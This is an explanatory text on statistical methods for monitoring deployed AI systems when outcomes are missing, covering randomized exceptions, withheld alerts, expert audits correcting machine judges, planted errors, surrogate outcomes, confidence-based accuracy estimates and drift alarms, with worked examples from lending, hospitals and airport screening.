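An overseer who lacks outcomes can sometimes create them by changing a few decisions at random. Otherwise, she can ask experts to judge a sample, plant errors to see who notices them, predict late results from early ones, or estimate the AI system's accuracy from its own outputs. Methods later in the list show her less of what happened and require more assumptions.

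### Lending to a few refused applicants

A bank can find out how refused applicants would repay by lending to some of them. The strict loan officer in the earlier example approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers defaulted. Her records were compatible with any default rate from 3% to 43% for the whole group. Suppose the bank now draws 40 of her 400 refused applicants by lottery, lends to them, and sees 10 default. That suggests a default rate of 25% among the refused, and an overall rate of

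0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 18%. It is narrower than the bounds the bank got by comparing her with a lenient colleague, and it will shrink further as the bank makes more lottery loans.

The lottery alone must decide which refused applicants are offered loans. If the officer drops winners who look unlikely to repay, the bank will again see outcomes only for people she selected. It can detect this by checking whether every winner was offered a loan and whether the winners' applications resemble those of the other refused applicants. The bank must also treat lottery borrowers like any others, because extra reminder calls would change the outcomes it wants to measure. It still has to wait three years for the final results.

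Collecting this information costs money. If a repaid loan earns the bank €800 and a default costs it €5,000, the 40 loans lose €26,000. The bank can lower the cost by giving applicants just below the cut-off a 20% chance of a loan and the riskiest applicants a 2% chance. Each borderline borrower then counts for 5 applicants and each of the riskiest borrowers for 50, so a single default among the riskiest can change the estimate a lot. The bank could also make the loans smaller, but it would then learn how people repay small loans, which may differ from how they repay larger ones.

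Some exceptions would be wrong or illegal. A loan the borrower can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank, and rules on responsible lending may forbid it. A judge can't release a defendant she considers dangerous in order to improve the court's statistics, and a platform can't leave illegal images online to see what happens. In such cases the lottery can cover only borderline decisions, and the bank or court learns nothing about the people excluded from the lottery.

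In child-welfare screening, sending a social worker to see a family is the cautious decision and also the one that reveals the outcome. An agency could send social workers to a random sample of the families reported in calls it would normally screen out. This would put no child in extra danger unless it took social workers away from more urgent cases. But it would intrude on families who had given little cause for concern, and the agency may have no legal power to visit them.

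### Switching the AI off for some people

If hospital staff act on an AI system's predictions, the hospital needs to know what happens to patients when nobody sees those predictions. It can switch the alerts off in randomly chosen wards, keep recording the scores there, and compare the outcomes of all patients in wards with and without alerts. It should randomize whole wards rather than individual patients, because a nurse alerted about one patient may also look more closely at the patient in the next bed.

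Choosing wards makes the trial much larger. Patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and infections, so their outcomes are correlated. If each ward has m patients and the correlation between them is ρ, then n patients provide only as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 20 wards of 500 patients and a correlation of just 0.01, the hospital's 10,000 patients count as about 1,700.

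Software companies run similar experiments on live users. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, mention A/B tests, which randomly give people different versions, and canary releases, which give a new version to a small share of users first. A canary release limits the damage from a bad update, but it allows a fair comparison only if the company picks the first users at random. Volunteers may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users.

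A hospital can justify withholding alerts while nobody knows whether they help, or when it can't introduce them everywhere at once and draws lots for which wards get them first. Once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives, the hospital can no longer justify switching them off just to check that they still work. It can still compare a new version with the old one, but this shows only which version is better, not how much either improves on having no alerts.

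The hospital should also watch what staff do in the wards without alerts. If nurses rotate between wards and bring new habits with them, patients without alerts will start to get the same extra care, and the trial will underestimate the benefit of the alerts.

### Combining a few expert audits with many machine scores

In an audit, experts judge a random sample of the AI system's outputs, and their judgements become the labels. This works well when an expert can establish the right answer, such as whether an assistant copied an applicant's income correctly. It does little for refused loans, because an expert's opinion on whether the applicant would have repaid is also a forecast.

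Experts are expensive, and reviewing 200 cases at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Many companies therefore use a machine judge, an AI model that scores another model's outputs, but a machine judge can err in the same direction on thousands of cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a few expert labels to correct many machine scores.

Suppose a machine judge reports errors in 10% of 10,000 outputs. Experts audit another 200 outputs, chosen at random from the same stream. The judge reports errors in 10% of these too, but the experts find errors in 14%. The judge's rate is therefore 4 points too low on the audited cases, and the corrected estimate for all outputs is

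judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the audited set) = 10% + (14% − 10%) = 14%.

The experts' 200 labels would have given 14% without any help from the judge. What the judge can add is precision. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − expert) / 200 + variance of judge's scores / 10,000),

where each score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The result depends on whether the judge and the experts find the same errors, so the two overall rates are not enough to calculate it.

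| Of 200 audited outputs | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts both find an error | 16 | 4 |
| Only the judge finds an error | 4 | 16 |
| Only the experts find an error | 12 | 24 |
| Margin with the judge's scores | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Margin from the audit alone | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

The error rate is 10% according to both judges and 14% according to both sets of experts. Using the good judge, the bank can estimate that the true error rate is probably between 10.1% and 17.9%. It would have needed about 300 audits to get an equally precise estimate without that judge. Using the poor judge makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it would.

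*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight λ, chosen from the data. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), simplified here, the estimate is

λ × judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − λ × judge's rate on the audited set).

With λ = 0, the bank uses only the audit, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. The best λ for the poor judge is about 0.07, which brings the margin back to 4.8 points. The best λ for the good judge is about 0.7, which lowers the margin slightly, to 3.7 points.

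Skipping the audit is much worse, because the judge's 10,000 scores alone give an estimate of 10%, which is wrong despite its margin of only 0.6 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared win rates between pairs of language models and found that, when the judge was substantially biased, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while corrected ones contained it about as often as they should.

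The correction relies on the audited cases being typical of the rest. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction that stays unbiased even when the audited cases differ from the rest, under an assumption about the judge that it calls mild and realistic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small audits can make corrected estimates unstable, and that a correction shared between models can fail because the judge may not be equally accurate on each.

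The warning matters most after an update. Suppose a new version makes slightly more errors and phrases them more convincingly, so the judge misses more of them. The judge now reports an error rate of 8%, and the bank adds the old correction of 4 points to get 12%. Experts would have found 15%, but the bank can't know that without a new audit.

Auditors should work without seeing the judge's verdict, since people often follow a persuasive machine verdict even when it is wrong, as happened in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues. Having two experts label some of the cases independently shows how much the labels depend on the expert.

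### Planting errors to test the overseer

Airport security officers inspect X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, but real bombs are so rare that an officer gets almost no feedback on whether she would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. This gives officers regular feedback and gives the airport a hit rate for each officer (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

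A bank can test its overseers in the same way by planting known errors among the AI outputs they review. Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors. Her catch rate is 70%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.127,

or about 13 points, so her true rate is probably between 57% and 83%. The bank can also use this rate to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she reported 14 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 14 / 0.7 = 20 in total, and she missed 6. Allowing for the uncertainty in her catch rate alone, the total could be anywhere from 17 to 24.

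The catch rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because someone who reports every output as an error catches all 50. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect the catch rate. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the same evidence.

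To measure both, the bank also needs outputs that it knows are correct, so that it can count false alarms. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The usual measure of response bias is

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2,

which is positive for people who are reluctant to report errors and negative for people who report them readily.

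| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Quick to report | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Guessing | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.5 |

The cautious reviewer and the quick one are equally good at recognising errors. The bank can help the cautious reviewer catch more by asking her to report smaller doubts and accepting more false alarms. The guessing reviewer has the same catch rate as the cautious one, but asking him to report more or fewer errors would achieve nothing. He needs better information or training. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, but the bank must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors.

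### Why planted errors may differ from real ones

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from one European airport's system. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the weapon looked badly placed or aligned or because no terrorist would have put it there. One image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a weapon in a bag. Officers at the airport caught 88% of planted threats on average, and the researchers think this figure probably overstates the share of real threats the officers would catch.

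The hit rates are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on planted threats also do better on a certification test. But 12% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real bombs that would get through.

Planted errors in AI outputs have the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If two thirds of the planted errors are obvious, she catches 70% of them. If only one third of the AI system's real errors are obvious, she catches 50% of those. The bank can make its tests more realistic by planting errors that the system made in the past, but somebody noticed those errors, so the hardest ones will still be missing.

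Frequent testing also changes reviewers' behaviour. People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less inclined to report one. If a bank plants an error in every tenth output, reviewers will be more alert than they would be with only real errors, which might occur in one output out of a hundred. This helps while the testing continues, but the measured catch rate won't apply once it stops.

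The clearest sign of trouble is that the planted errors reviewers catch differ from the real errors that later outcomes reveal. A bank should also ask reviewers whether they can tell which cases are planted. It has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, which matters even more in a hospital, where the error might be a wrong dose.

Regulators could ask for such tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast them with checklists for the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can easily tick a box saying that an overseer knows about her tendency to trust AI too much, but this doesn't show that she catches errors. Watching overseers at work would show whether they do, but it takes considerable expertise and money. It is still unclear how often companies would have to repeat the tests, for example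 after system updates or staff changes.

### Using early results to predict late ones

A surrogate outcome is an early result that stands in for a later one. A bank that makes three-year loans might use missed payments in the first six months in place of eventual default. It could also combine several early results, such as missed payments, overdraft use and changes of job, into one prediction of default, which economists call a surrogate index.

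The bank builds the index from old loans, for which it knows both the early results and the final outcome. Suppose 5% of old borrowers with no missed payment in the first six months later defaulted, compared with 40% of those who had missed one. Under the old AI system, 10% of borrowers missed an early payment, which gives an expected default rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

Under a new system, only 6% miss an early payment. The index falls to 7.1%, so the bank can estimate the improvement after six months instead of three years.

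The estimate depends on two strong assumptions. Whatever the new system changes about eventual default has to show up in the early results, and each early result has to mean the same as before. Suppose the bank also lets the new borrowers postpone their first payments. Now only 2% miss a payment in six months, and the index falls to 5.7%. But the postponed debts grow, and 10% of the borrowers without an early missed payment eventually default. The real default rate is

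0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 10.6%.

An early measure can improve while the final outcome gets worse. This happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

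*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals need new ways to approximate missing labels when they monitor AI, building on the surrogate endpoints already used in clinical trials. A bank or hospital that uses an index of early results to estimate final outcomes should keep collecting those outcomes and compare them with the index. If borrowers with the same early results start to default more often than before, the index no longer predicts defaults reliably. The index is easy to calculate once the old records exist, but the bank can't detect this failure until the final outcomes arrive.

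### Estimating accuracy from the AI's own confidence

Many AI systems attach a probability to each output. If these probabilities are calibrated, an overseer can calculate how many errors to expect without seeing a single outcome. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for yes-or-no predictions:

- Expected true alarms are the sum of the predicted risks of all flagged cases.
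- Expected false alarms are the sum of (1 − risk) over the same cases.
- Expected misses are the sum of the predicted risks of all unflagged cases.

The hospital that flags 200 of its 1,000 patients can estimate its precision and recall on the day of the predictions. If the flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 40% and the others 2.5%, it should expect 80 true alarms, 120 false alarms and 20 misses, which gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%.

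*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that average confidence matches the real share of correct verdicts if the confidence scores are calibrated to the cases arriving now. But the hospital can't check this calibration without labels for some of those cases, and it doesn't have them. It can calibrate on old labelled cases instead, but then it has to assume that nothing important has changed.

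*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate error rates on unlabelled cases from a system's confidence scores, without treating the scores as literal probabilities. Suppose a system got 10% of old labelled cases wrong. The overseer finds the score that 10% of all the labelled cases fell below, say 0.7. If 16% of new cases fall below 0.7, she estimates an error rate of 16%. In tests on image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

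Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. An overseer can work out accuracy on new, unlabelled cases only if her assumptions determine how the right answers relate to those cases. Suppose, for example, that a credit model predicts default for everyone who has missed a phone bill. Among 1,000 old applicants, 200 defaulted and 800 repaid.

| Old applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
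|---|---|---|
| Missed a phone bill | 160 | 160 |
| Paid every phone bill | 40 | 640 |

The model was wrong about the 160 who missed a bill but repaid and the 40 who paid every bill but defaulted, so its error rate was 20%. Now half of all new applicants have missed a phone bill, up from 32%. There are at least two explanations:

- The bank is attracting more people who miss phone bills, and such people default as often as before. The model is wrong about 50% of them and about 6% of the others, so its error rate is now 28%.
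- A recession has raised the share of defaulters from 20% to 50%, but defaulters and repayers miss phone bills as often as before. The model is wrong about a fifth of each group, so its error rate is still 20%.

The applications, the model's predictions and its confidence scores look the same in both cases, so the bank can't use them to calculate which error rate is right. If the bank can't rule out other changes too, the error rate could be almost anything.

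### How well the estimates work in recent tests

These methods can still be useful if the changes that happen in practice are mostly ones they can handle. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based estimates on photographs and images of skin lesions under 197 kinds of change, including artificially degraded photographs and skin images from other institutions. Four existing methods misestimated accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Calibrating confidence separately for each class, such as each type of lesion, reduced the average error to 5.8 points, and the best of these adjusted methods had an average error of 2.9 points.

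Estimates that are off by about 6 points on average can reveal a collapse in performance, but they can't distinguish a 5% error rate from a 7% one. In one test on photographs of only the two rarest classes, the estimates were off by 27 points with the usual calibration and about 22 points with separate calibration for each class. Models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones, so one adjustment for all classes can't correct both. Precision was also hard to estimate, with an average error of 27 points even after separate calibration, so such an estimate would be little help to a clinic that mainly wants to know how many of its cancer warnings are false.

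Leest and colleagues tested what happens when an overseer assumes the wrong kind of change. Their model predicted which customers would cancel a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In another, a fault in the company's database recorded zero activity for half of the customers, although they were listening as much as before. A third scenario combined the two. They estimated the model's F1 score, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, and measured how far each estimate was from the actual score.

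| What changed | Error if assuming no change | Error when reweighting old cases | Error when assuming a recording fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gave almost perfect estimates when customers' behaviour had changed. When the database failed, reweighting did worse than assuming nothing had happened, because it treated the missing records as thousands of inactive customers who were likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues recommend recording faults in the data pipeline separately and reproducing both kinds of change on old labelled cases. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it requires the company to know which part of its pipeline broke.

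### Alarms that need no labels

A drift alarm warns the overseer that new cases differ from old ones, or that the model may be handling them badly, but it gives no accuracy figure. Many companies already track changes in their data to get such warnings, though Leest and colleagues note that these measures are only weakly related to real losses in accuracy.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built an alarm called D3M that is meant to ignore harmless changes. It works in three steps:

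1. Train the model so that it also produces many slightly different variants of itself, all consistent with the training data.
2. On familiar cases, record how often the variant that disagrees most with the main model does so. Repeat this many times to find the normal range.
3. On new cases, raise the alarm if the disagreement is above nearly all of that range.

Variants should agree where the training data determined the answer and disagree where it did not. The researchers compared D3M with seven other alarms on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so an alarm that went off at random would catch 10% of the failures. The table shows how often four of the alarms detected the drop in accuracy from 50 unlabelled cases.

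| Alarm | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier alarm based on disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| A classifier trained to tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| A statistical comparison of old and new data (MMD-D) | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The classifier was the best of the eight alarms on the heart records but worse than a random alarm on the photographs, where the change was subtle. An overseer would not know in advance which result to expect. D3M and Detectron were more dependable, but Detectron needs the original training data. On the heart records, D3M's results varied widely between repeated runs, and with only 10 cases it detected 38% of the failures.

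Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed in the years after its training, and D3M rarely raised a false alarm. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, its accuracy clearly fell, and all the alarms detected the drop.

An alarm costs little to run, but with a 10% false-alarm rate, a hospital that checks every week should expect about five false alarms a year. Silence is also weak evidence that all is well, because an alarm that monitors only applications can't detect a change like the layoffs in the earlier example. An alarm is therefore best used to decide when to pay for an audit.

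### Choosing a method, and repeating it after updates

The bank can reuse some of this data after it updates the model. Whether a lottery borrower repaid is a fact about the borrower, so the bank can use it to test a new version. It can also reuse expert labels for questions with a fixed answer, such as an applicant's income, as long as the new version did not train on them. The bank needs to replace these labels only when the applicants or the economy change.

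When the AI system changes, any measurement of the system itself, or of how people respond to it, has to be redone. That includes trials of its effect, corrections to a machine judge, confidence calibration and the normal range of a drift alarm. Tests with planted errors also need new errors, because a reviewer who has learned to catch the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's.

| Why outcomes are missing or misleading | Method | What has to be true | After every update |
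|---|---|---|---|
| The decision hides the outcome | Random exceptions | The lottery really decides and covers every kind of case | Reuse the outcomes to test the new version |
| Acting on a prediction changes the outcome | Randomly withholding the AI | People without the AI are unaffected by it | Repeat |
| No later event settles the answer | Expert audit of a random sample | The experts are right | Reuse labels with a fixed answer; audit new written answers |
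| There are too many cases for experts | Machine judge with an audit correction | The audited cases are typical | Repeat the audit |
| Failures are too rare for overseers to learn from | Seeded cases | Planted errors resemble real ones | Repeat with new errors |
| Outcomes arrive late | Surrogate outcomes | Early results capture the whole effect and keep their meaning | Check again as final outcomes arrive |
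| The mix of cases has changed | Confidence-based estimate | Confidence is still calibrated | Recalibrate on labelled cases |
| Nobody knows whether anything has changed | Drift alarm | Harmful changes are visible without labels | Measure the normal range again |
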